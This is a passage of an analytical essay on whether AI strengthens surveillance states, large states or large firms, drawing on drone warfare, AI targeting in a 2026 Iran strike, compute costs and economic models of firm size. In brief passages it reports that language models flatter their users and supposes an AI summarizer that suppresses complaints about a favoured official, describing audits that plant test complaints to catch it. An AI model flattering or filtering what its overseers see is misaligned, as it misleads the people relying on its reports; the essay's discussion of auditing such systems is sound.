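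By the same arithmetic, AI is better suited to monitoring officials than citizens, because theft is much more common among tax collectors than rebellion is among citizens. If 200 of 1,000 tax collectors steal, a system that is 99 percent accurate flags 198 thieves and 8 honest collectors, so a ruler can act on the list with little further checking.

A government can reduce false alarms by checking the people on its list again, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. If a second test is also 99 percent accurate and makes different mistakes from the first, it cuts the 10,000 innocent people on the list to 100 and keeps nearly all ten threats. In the past, a second test meant sending someone to read a suspect's letters. If 10,000 suspects each send 40 messages a day, and a reader can get through 5,000 a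 day, the police need 80 readers. With a language model, they could do the same work with hardly any. But if both tests rely on the same messages, they may make the same mistakes, such as flagging a sarcastic joke as a threat.

Whether false alarms matter also depends on how the police respond to them. Suppose an officer needs two days to clear each innocent suspect. Clearing all those flagged in one scan of the million people then takes 20,000 days, the work of about 80 officers for a year, which a rich police state could afford. If the state scans every month and flags different people each time, it needs 960 officers.

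A ruler who cares little about injustice may not bother to clear suspects, and can instead give all of them a warning or a travel ban. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the resentment to build to a dangerous level, and point to the phone-based health codes that China used during the pandemic. A code turned red if the system flagged its holder as possibly infected, and a red code could confine someone to their home. Mistakes were common and appeals rarely worked. In November 2022 protests broke out in many cities, and in December the government abruptly dropped most of its restrictions.

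The health codes probably added to public anger, but so did three years of lockdowns, and the economy was also under strain. We therefore can't tell from this episode how many false alarms a population will tolerate. The authorities later detained or pressured some of the protesters, which suggests that surveillance was less useful for preventing the protests than for punishing people who had joined them.

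### Fear, censorship and false data

When people know the government is watching, they invent code words, leave their phones at home or move to private conversations. A system trained on their past behaviour then looks for signals they have learned to avoid. Language models make code words less effective because they can use context to interpret new slang, which a list of banned words would mostly miss, but they can't analyse conversations that nobody recorded.

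In November 2022, protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. People still understood what the sheets meant, and an AI system could have learned to recognize them within hours. But the authorities' main problem was that a great many people with the same grievance were in the streets at once.

Fear also hides discontent from the ruler. The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people pretend to hold views that are safer than their own. If everyone praises the government online, using AI to read every post will make the government look popular. Collecting more posts does not help, because the people who write them all have the same reason to lie. A government could learn more from behavior that people are less likely to fake, such as moving their savings abroad, though this reveals less about what they object to.

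Local officials can distort the data as well. They may hide reports of unrest if the central government rewards stability, or exaggerate threats if it rewards vigilance. They can also use surveillance systems for their own purposes. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province tried to travel to protest over frozen bank accounts, local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. The health codes, a tool for controlling citizens, had given officials a new power that the central government then had to supervise. A state that relies more on surveillance of its people therefore has a greater need for reliable surveillance of the officials who operate it.

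### Can rulers check the systems they depend on?

A ruler who can't read a million reports has to trust the people or AI systems that summarize them. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses examples from Chinese history to argue that power can pass to those who prepare a ruler's information, even if the ruler still signs every decision. In the third century BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to the Qin emperor and called it a horse. The emperor asked the other officials what they saw. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who said it was a deer, and after that few officials dared to contradict him in front of the emperor. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs began as messengers between the emperor and his commanders, but came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent.

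AI systems now do similar work when they search files, rank documents and draft recommendations. An official with many drafts to approve will seldom check the original records. Language models also tend to agree with their users' beliefs, because people rate agreeable answers highly during training. A ruler could end up with an AI adviser that flatters him as terrified officials flattered the chancellor Zhao Gao, though the AI would have no plan to take power.

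Niu tested part of the argument with data on countries from 2016 to 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that these governments deal with failures internally, so the public doesn't hear about them. But this pattern is weak evidence for the argument, because it would also appear if capable governments had fewer failures.

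Rulers can also check software in ways they could never check chancellors. They can give the same files to several systems from different developers and compare the summaries, though systems trained on similar data may share blind spots. They can plant false complaints to see whether a system passes them on. If it hides one in ten complaints about a favoured governor, 50 planted complaints about that governor would have a more than 99 percent chance of revealing this, provided the system treats them like real ones. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, test results and every change of version, so that courts can check whether the agency has tested it properly.

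Most rulers couldn't run these checks themselves, so they would depend on the engineers who maintain the systems. These engineers would hold a position much like that of the Tang eunuchs. Rulers would then have the problem of controlling the engineers, a smaller group than the officials, which may be easier to watch but can do more damage if it is disloyal.

### Knowing about a problem and acting on it

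Monitoring gives a government information, but the government usually needs people, money or force to act on it. Suppose a government receives a million two-page petitions a year. A clerk who reads 200 pages a day would need 10,000 working days to read them all, so the government needs 40 clerks. If one petition in twenty deserves a week's investigation, it also needs 1,000 inspectors. Replacing the clerks with a language model would therefore cut the staff by only about 4 percent. AI could also do some of the inspectors' work, such as comparing accounts, but someone may still have to visit a village and arrest its magistrate.

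The studies of officials fit this pattern. Paraguay's phones worked because each adviser already had a supervisor nearby who could reprimand him. Chinese counties tightened their control of villages when they had the revenue to pay for it.

Software can carry out some punishments by itself, at almost no cost per person. It can block a train ticket, freeze a bank account or turn a health code red. These punishments work best on individuals and on people who depend on the state's digital systems. They are much less effective against a crowd that has already decided to risk them.

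After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke its dress code. Many women kept defying the code, and in January 2026 millions joined protests across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Even with the cameras, the government still needed thousands of men willing to shoot, though cameras meant to enforce a dress code are a poor test of whether surveillance can prevent an uprising.

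The same limit applies to a distant governor. If AI makes theft as easy to detect in a remote province as in the capital, distance no longer protects a dishonest official who depends on the ruler for his post. But a governor with his own troops and tax revenue can ignore a dismissal, however good the evidence against him. To remove him, the ruler needs an army that can reach the province and will obey orders when it gets there.

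## Do AI weapons and the cost of AI favour large states?

Cheap drones guided by AI help a small force hurt a large state, while the cost of the most advanced AI systems favours whoever has the most money. People who write about AI and the state therefore disagree about which states it will strengthen. So far, rich states have gained at the expense of poor ones, and borders have hardly changed.

### Drones far behind the border

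On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases across Russia with 117 small drones that its agents had hidden in trucks near the targets. Twelve days later, Israel launched small drones from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites just before it began bombing the country.

Sims argues in *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (The New Atlantis, 2026) that such attacks take away an old advantage of large states. Armies weaken as they advance, so governments could assume that bases and depots deep inside their territory were safe. Now a driver can carry the weapons there without knowing what is in his container.

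Sims expects small groups in weak states to attack power stations and water plants until the government controls some regions only in name. Warlords or companies might then take over those regions, as the Hudson's Bay Company once governed large parts of North America for Britain. Strong states, however, would survive by using AI to watch their people and guard their borders, which would make them more centralized.

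A large state has less border to guard for its area than a small one. A square state 500 km across has 8 km of border for every 1,000 km² of land, while one 1,000 km across has only 4 km. If guarding the border is enough, the larger state pays half as much to protect each square kilometre. If drones let attackers appear anywhere, both states need guards everywhere and pay the same per square kilometre, so the larger state loses its advantage but is no worse off than the smaller one. Large states still save in other ways, since one radar design or spy agency can serve the whole country.

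The table gives estimates of Russia's losses on 1 June reported in TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb*, AviationNews.eu's *U.S. Estimates Ukraine Destroyed 10 Russian Warplanes in Weekend Drone Strikes* and Swissinfo.

| Who made the estimate | Aircraft | Cost of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 41 damaged or destroyed | $7 billion |
| A senior NATO official | About 40 damaged, 10 to 13 of them destroyed | Not given |
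| US officials | Up to 20 damaged, about 10 of them destroyed | Not given |
| Russia | 11 lost | $26 million |

Ukraine gives only a combined figure, but everyone else puts the number of aircraft lost at 10 to 13. The cost of the drones is not on record, but BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* puts small commercial models at under $1,000. Even at $2,000 each, 117 drones would have cost $234,000, less than 1 percent of the damage Russia admitted.

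### Can small groups keep up such attacks?

The Ukrainian operation required much more than cheap drones. Ukraine's state security service ran it (Soufan Center, 2025), and Digital Today reports that it took 18 months to prepare. Agents smuggled parts into Russia, assembled the drones there and activated them through Russian mobile networks. The deepest strike hit a base in Siberia about 4,300 km from Ukraine. Israel likewise relied on years of intelligence work, and had an air force ready to exploit the gap the drones opened. Both attacks show what a capable state can do to a larger one, but they are weak evidence about what a gang or a rebel group can do.

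But armed groups have taken up drones quickly. Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups* cites a count by ACLED, which monitors conflicts, of 469 groups that had used a drone at least once in five years, up from 10 in 2020. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026).

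These groups are also becoming more skilled. *Ai-enabled purple teaming for counter-drone security in Sahel* (Milnes, 2026) describes four groups in West Africa that fly armed drones. Some of the drones are steered through an optical fibre, so radio jamming does not work on them, and one attack used 25 drones at once.

But this is still tiny compared with a war between states. Colombia's 149 attacks come to about three a week. In Mexico, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports 221 attacks by criminal groups over five years, or fewer than one a week. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million drones in 2025, or about 12,000 a day, according to a Kyiv Independent headline cited by EPIS Thinktank. Drones cause an estimated 70 percent of casualties in that war (Carnegie Endowment (2026)), but only because two industrial states keep replacing the ones they lose.

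The rebels who have won the most territory with drones had the support of a state. The M23 movement failed in eastern Congo in 2012–13, when it had no air support. In its later offensive, it captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in the area, with the help of Rwandan drone strikes, according to Lawfare. It still needed fighters on the ground to occupy the cities.

A small group can therefore make a region expensive to govern even if it can't govern the region itself. This is closer to the disputed land that Adamson and Kimbrough's model predicts when weapons are cheap than to a world of small, secure states. AI could still shift the balance toward such groups if it replaced the skilled people they lack. In one test by Epoch AI, a research group, a freely available model built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received, for about $1,000 per attack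 (*Open-weight models*).

### AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Large military powers use AI to find targets faster than human analysts can. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers used the Maven Smart System, a program from Palantir. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the system reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. According to The Decoder, the military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note that one of them was a school.

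That school was in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths there, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Accounts of the cause differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. By September, people involved in an unpublished Pentagon review were blaming old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Three sources cited in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) said officers had ignored warnings to check the old data because they wanted to move quickly.

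These accounts are compatible. People made the decisions, but software that produces targets in minutes leaves them less time to notice that a record is out of date. Speed also increases the number of ordinary mistakes. Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, which Air Force Times cites, show that Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. If analysts checked 100 objects a day and the software checked 1,000, the analysts would make 16 mistakes and the software would make 400. Newer versions may be more accurate. After Minab, the American command for the region tightened its procedures and added AI checks of old intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

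AI targeting favours states that can already afford satellites and long-range missiles, because the software is of little use without them. It helps those states destroy things at a great distance, but doesn't give them the local knowledge they would need to govern there. In Minab, for example, newer satellite images showed that the school had its own walls and entrance, but apparently nobody compared them with the old ones.

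### What the largest AI systems cost

The strongest reason to expect AI to favour large states is the cost of building it. In November 2026, the largest AI data centre could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average (Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026)). Microsoft is building a data centre in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

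*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will cost $200 billion if earlier trends continue. That is 1 percent of a year's output for a state with a $20 trillion economy and 40 percent for one with a $500 billion economy. A fixed cost like this favours larger states, as in Alesina and Spolaore's model.

Ownership of AI computing power is already concentrated. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But companies own most of it. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They were on course to spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The American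 government gains military power from this computing power only to the extent that it can make the owners cooperate.

In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak contrasts AI with the small, cheap machines that spread computing in the 1970s beyond the few organizations that could afford a mainframe. AI has moved the other way, because the known method of making it more intelligent is to use more chips, data and energy. Barak worries that the few who can pay will capture most of the benefit, and that concentrated power could be the "default path". He also insists that this isn't inevitable, since voters and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency to keep power divided.

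### Free models and rented chips

A state can use a good AI without building the best one. Developers of open-weight models publish the files anyone needs to run them. In early 2026 the best of these models were about four months behind the best private ones, and in October they were six to seven months behind in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI. Smaller models are also improving. Stanford HAI (2026) describes one that matches a model almost 90 times its size on several tests. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen too, although the newest models cost more to run than earlier ones.

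How much a four-month delay matters depends on how fast AI improves. If AI's ability, on some measure, doubles every year, a state four months behind has 79 percent of the leader's ability. If it doubled every month, the same state would have 6 percent.

A state also needs chips to run a free model. One copy may be enough to draft a tax law, but a state that has to search all its software for weaknesses before an attacker finds them may need a million copies. It can rent the chips to run them. Epoch AI reports that most leading AI developers rent theirs, and that renting across borders is generally allowed, even for Chinese customers. Ten small states could also split the cost of a $200 billion system, at $20 billion each, without merging their governments.

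A country that rents out AI machines can cut off access to them, so a government that runs its tax office and air defence on another country's machines loses some of its independence, even though it keeps its borders. Large states are not self-sufficient either, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a lead in AI might become overwhelming without a war. If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. But if AI and robots could do all human work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, output after t years is

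Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. The table shows two countries that start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. With k = 0.0005, they begin by growing at 3 and 2 percent a year.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
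| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output soon after year 33, so it has to fail before then. It is unclear whether growth would speed up for long enough to matter, and Forethought concedes that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed it up much.

Even if growth did accelerate, the leader might not outgrow the rest of the world. Other countries could, for example, trade with one another and grow as a single bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of everyone else would start three times as large and grow faster. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined. Forethought thinks an AI lead could raise the United States' share to about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain in the industrial revolution. It also notes that the United States and its allies together already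 produce more than half.

The leader also depends on foreign suppliers. Forethought considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. That would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged, but few governments would choose it.

Copying is the most serious obstacle. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. To prevent such copying, the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, although most of the world's factories and workers are there. If American AI taught German workers to build robots, the robots would be in Germany. Forethought thinks the leader could succeed only with a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by an alliance that restricts exports to its rivals or by a small group that has seized power. American controls on chip exports are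 a partial test. They have kept China far behind, although Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

Forethought also doesn't consider that rivals might attack before they fell too far behind. Producing 98 percent of world output would not in itself give a country more land. The country could probably buy or conquer some, but might have little reason to if it could get what it wanted by trade or threats.

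### Rulers who don't need soldiers

Rulers have always needed enough people willing to fight for them. Drones have already reduced that need in wars abroad. Goxho (2026) writes that Western governments turned to drones and local allies after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan because these let them intervene without the political damage of their own soldiers' deaths.

In Alesina and Spolaore's model, rulers who need less support prefer larger states. If machines replaced most soldiers and police, and the share of subjects whom rulers had to satisfy fell from 1/8 to 1/32, rulers would divide the world in the earlier example into 2 or 3 states instead of 5.

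Obedient machines could also remove the danger that a distant general will rebel. An empire threatened from both sides could defend itself more cheaply with two armies than with one in the middle, but emperors could not trust the second commander. A ruler who controlled both armies' machines from the capital could hold the whole territory, provided he could trust the engineers who maintained them.

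The same machines might make a large population less valuable to a ruler. If he doesn't need people as soldiers or taxpayers, he gains little by annexing a crowded province, and may care more about land with minerals, electricity and data centres. States could then grow in area but not in population.

No army is close to this yet. In Sudan, drones have added to the manpower of both sides without replacing it (Carnegie Endowment). Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian source who said automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

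### Which states gain now?

Wealth and skill currently matter more than size. Israel has about a ninth as many people as Iran and a tiny fraction of its land, yet it disabled much of Iran's air defence. Small rich states can buy drones, rent chips and hire engineers, while a large poor state such as Congo can't afford to watch all the territory it has to defend.

The most likely change in the next few years is therefore that weak governments lose control of outlying regions while their official borders stay the same. The advantage would shift towards the largest states, or alliances of states, if AI began to improve so fast that being a few months behind was decisive, and if those in the lead could stop others from copying or renting their AI. The first condition may be getting closer, but the second isn't met while the best free models are only months behind theirs.

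## What limits the size of firms, and would AI raise the limit?

Like a government, a company's head office has to find out what is happening in distant places, give orders and make sure people follow them. There are millions of firms and only about two hundred states, so economists could study these problems more closely in firms. They disagree about whether AI will make firms larger, because it could lower both the cost of managing people and the cost of buying from outsiders.

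### Managing or buying

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people can buy what they need from one another. He answered that using a market has a cost. A buyer has to find sellers, compare prices, negotiate a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. A firm avoids much of this by employing people and telling them what to do, but then it has to pay for managing them. It stops growing when managing one more activity would cost more than buying it from someone else.

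Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, calls this idea a tautology, which Coase wryly defined as "a proposition that is clearly right". It becomes useful only if we know how the two costs change. Suppose buying any activity costs m, and managing the nth activity costs cn because each new one stretches the managers further. The firm then grows until

n = m/c

If m is 60 and c is 3, the firm manages 20 activities and buys the rest. If AI halved the cost of management, the firm would grow to 40 activities. It would shrink to 10 if AI halved the cost of buying instead, and stay at 20 if AI halved both. Similarly, in Alesina and Spolaore's model of states, a fall in the fixed cost of government can cancel out the effect of a fall in the burden of distance on a state's size.

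### Orders that pass through many layers

Management becomes more expensive as a firm grows, partly because one person can supervise only so many others. A larger firm needs more layers of managers, and Williamson argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) that top managers lose some control at each layer.

In an invented example, each manager supervises ten people and passes on 90 percent of what his boss wanted, filling in the rest with guesses. After three layers, 73 percent of the original order is left. A worker who followed the order exactly would produce output worth 100 a day, so one who follows 73 percent of it produces 73. Each worker costs the firm 70 a day, including a share of the managers' pay. The table shows the profit per worker, and how it changes if each manager passes on 95 percent instead.

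| Layers | Workers | Profit per worker (90% passed on) | Profit per worker (95% passed on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 10,000 | −4 | 11 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | −17 | 4 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | −22 | −0.2 |

Halving the distortion raises the size of the largest profitable firm from 1,000 workers to a million. AI could halve it by delivering the original order to every worker, or by summarizing reports more faithfully than a middle manager would. AI could also let each manager supervise more people. If a manager could supervise 32 people instead of ten, a firm of about 1,000 workers would need two layers of managers instead of three.

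Loss of control doesn't always limit a firm's size. The economists Calvo and Wellisz showed in 1978 that the number of layers sets a limit only if employees know when their supervisors are checking on them. Software that can review any hour of anyone's work makes checks unpredictable and cheap, though employees may still concentrate on whatever it measures, as Chinese officials did with pollution sensors.

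Other economists doubt that better communication solves the problem permanently. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) simulates a version of Williamson's model in which the quality of communication changes over time. It conjectures from the results that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. This would explain why firms decline with age better than it would explain why they stop growing, and a simulation can show only that the idea is plausible.

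Managers may also enjoy power for its own sake. In a model by Dessein and Holden (2021), such managers keep too many decisions for themselves, so a firm does best with fewer layers and a narrower range of activities. An AI manager that didn't enjoy power would remove this reason to keep firms small.

### Workers who ask for help

The economist Luis Garicano explained hierarchy in 2000 as a way to save on knowledge. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rare ones to managers, who answer questions instead of producing anything themselves. If N workers each meet one problem a day, can solve a share F of them, and take up a fraction h of a manager's day with each question, the firm needs

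Nh(1 − F)

managers. With 100 workers who can solve 80 percent of their problems, and questions that take a quarter of a day, that is 5 managers.

The firm could also train its workers to need less help. Suppose training a worker to solve 80 percent of the problems costs 10 a day, training a worker to solve 95 percent costs 20 a day, and a manager costs 200 a day. The table gives the total cost per worker of training and managers.

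| Conditions | Workers solve 80% | Workers solve 95% | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question takes half a day | 30 | 25 | Train the workers |
| A question takes a quarter of a day | 20 | 22.5 | Ask managers |
| A question takes a quarter of a day and training costs half as much | 15 | 12.5 | Train the workers |

Cheaper communication moves decisions up to managers, because asking becomes cheaper than learning. Cheaper knowledge moves them back down.

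*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without head office's approval, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The researchers matched the answers with records of each firm's technology.

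Both predictions held. Plant managers had more freedom in firms with planning software, which puts data on stock, orders and finance into one database. Where workers used software to design and make parts, they had more freedom and their plant managers supervised more people. Plant managers had less freedom in firms with internal networks, which make communication easier. Workers also had less freedom in these firms, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

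The effects were small. In the 2010 version of the study, planning software was associated with about 0.12 standard deviations more autonomy for plant managers and networks with about 0.11 less, so autonomy would hardly have changed in a firm that adopted both. The software probably caused some of the difference. Firms closer to the birthplace of SAP, the first major seller of planning software, were more likely to have it, and the link between software and autonomy was stronger when the researchers used only the variation in adoption explained by this distance.

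The telegraph and the railway helped create the modern corporation in the nineteenth century. Railway companies had to coordinate trains over hundreds of miles, so they used telegraph messages and layers of salaried managers. Manufacturers and retailers then used the same lines to serve national markets. The two inventions therefore enlarged firms, although they did not enlarge the average state.

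AI lowers both of Garicano's costs, because a worker who can ask a language model how to fix a machine has less need to learn how or to ask a manager. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024) adds that one algorithm can run on every available computer, whereas a human expert's time limits how many people can use his knowledge. But if head office writes the model's instructions, it has decided how to fix the machine, even though no manager took part. The worker may then have all the answers he needs but no choice about what to do, whereas in Garicano's theory the person who knows the answer makes the decision.

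### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could get that information. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorries will travel half empty this week. Such knowledge is hard to write down and may be out of date by the time it reaches the board.

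Prices let people use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine fails, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Hayek therefore thought that the people on the spot should make the decisions. His argument applies to a large firm's head office as well as to a government.

Acemoglu (2023) wrote that AI may have fundamentally changed this debate. A column in the Khaleej Times points out that Hayek was writing about knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics", which implies that even a very powerful language model couldn't use it. The column also questions whether markets will keep information dispersed if a few large companies control the leading AI systems.

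Part of Hayek's argument depended on the technology of 1945. Tills, sensors and recorded calls now immediately capture much of what only a shopkeeper or foreman used to know. But people also have reasons to keep what they know to themselves, and better recording doesn't remove those reasons.

### When does centralization win?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turned Hayek's argument into a model of who should own a firm's assets. Ownership matters in their model because no contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out.

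Two cafés might each have a manager and share a head office. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes, but no contract can require this effort. The managers and head office later divide the earnings according to what each adds to every group that they could have formed. If a manager owns her café, she could run it alone, so she has a stronger bargaining position and a reason to make the effort. If head office owns it, she can't run it alone, but her effort may be worth more because head office coordinates both cafés.

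Let her extra effort be worth 1 when she and head office run her café together. It is worth λ when head office directs both cafés, and α when she works alone. With two managers, the rule for dividing the earnings gives a weight of 1/6 to what she adds when only head office is present, and 1/2 to what she adds alone. What she adds when all three work together counts equally under either form of ownership, so it drops out. The remaining reward for effort is λ/6 if head office owns the cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. The first is larger when

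λ > 1 + 3α

If she could produce 30 percent of the value alone, this condition favours centralization only when coordination makes her effort at least 1.9 times as valuable.

The argument so far assumes that head office can use everything the managers know. If a manager can't pass on what she knows, as in the case Hayek described, head office can't run her café without her. Taking ownership away from her then gives her less reason to make an effort and gains nothing, so local ownership is always better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI changes this by turning local knowledge into data that a firm can copy and move.

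Head office also has to be able to process that data. If a firm has N units and head office can handle only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The table shows the result for ten units when α is 0.3.

| Units head office can process | Coordination gain needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.83 |
| 5 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 1.37 |

For a large firm, the condition is roughly N < λK/(1 + α), so if AI doubles the number of units that head office can process, head office can direct about twice as many.

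Centralization is always better above either threshold, but it can also be better below it, for instance if head office's own effort matters a great deal. So the fall in the threshold from 2.73 to 1.37 doesn't show that firms with gains between those numbers used to be better off decentralized.

In the model, head office also meets no resistance when it takes a manager's knowledge. But a manager who expects the firm to copy what she learns and then replace her has good reason to learn less or hide what she knows, much as Chinese magistrates hid their income from the court. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralization could weaken people's incentives to acquire skills.

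They also expect some decisions to stay local, because AI systems have little data on rare situations and a drone in combat may have to react before a distant controller can answer. But they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

### Evidence from shops

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from retail. In the 1980s the American bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

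Large chains grew at the same time. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across the American private sector, the share of an industry held by its four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

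These figures fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. They measure who made the sales, and a large chain can still let its store managers decide what to stock. Mergers and cheap imports could also have helped large chains grow. Bloom and colleagues did measure who makes decisions. They found that plant managers had more freedom in firms with a shared company database, although about three quarters of the IT managers they surveyed said such systems gave top management better information. A head office with better information doesn't always make more decisions itself, and may delegate more readily because it can check the results.

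Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms that invested heavily in information technology grew more in sales than in staff. The answer therefore depends on whether we measure a firm's size by sales or by staff, much as a state can gain land without gaining many people. A firm that sells more with the same staff doesn't need more managers, so it also avoids the problem of layers.

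Nearly all of this evidence predates modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research whether firms that adopt AI centralize their decisions. Their one example of an AI in charge is an experiment in which Anthropic let a language model run a small shop. The model made some very bad choices and earned no profit.

### Why AI might make firms smaller

AI can also lower the cost of buying, the other side of Coase's comparison. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe AI agents that act for a person or firm in a market. An agent can ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes, negotiate with all of them at once and check that the chosen one delivers, at little extra cost. The researchers expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. They don't say that firms will shrink, but by Coase's rule firms should shrink if buying becomes cheaper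 and managing doesn't.

Buying may not become as easy as this suggests. If every job seeker's AI agent sends a thousand tailored applications, employers will have to spend more time sorting them. Sellers who know that software is comparing their prices may make them harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

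In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. He points out that a franchise's hard-to-copy knowledge is often at head office, in skills such as marketing and managing suppliers, while local managers follow a manual. AI could give that knowledge to the owner of a single restaurant, who could then forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it at developing new ideas.

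In the café model, Goldfarb's argument means that AI raises α, the share of the value a manager can produce alone. If α rises from 0.3 to 0.9 in a firm whose head office can already process all ten units, the coordination gain needed rises from 1.37 to 2.1. But if AI also raises head office's capacity from five units to ten, the same rise in α leaves the gain needed lower than before, at 2.1 instead of 2.73. A larger rise in α could outweigh the extra capacity. If α rose from 0 to 1, so that managers went from producing nothing alone to producing the full value, the gain needed would rise from 2 to 2.2 even with the same doubling of capacity.

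The model assumes that only a head office can coordinate the cafés. Goldfarb notes that online marketplaces such as Amazon and Shopify give small sellers access to payments, delivery and data analysis while leaving business decisions to the sellers. A marketplace can still become very powerful. Shahidi and colleagues expect some platforms to offer customers the platform's own agents, which may steer customers towards products that earn the platform more. Many small sellers could then depend on one very large firm.

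Goldfarb's case also requires AI to be widely available. He reports that 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024, a faster rate of adoption than for computers or the internet. But having the same tools as Walmart doesn't give a small shop the same data.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that one person will be able to run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite this as a sign of concentration, while Goldfarb cites it too but thinks it could equally mean radical decentralization. Such a firm would have a large market value but the smallest possible staff. Whether power became more concentrated would depend on how many of these firms there were.

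### Can AI agents replace managers and workers?

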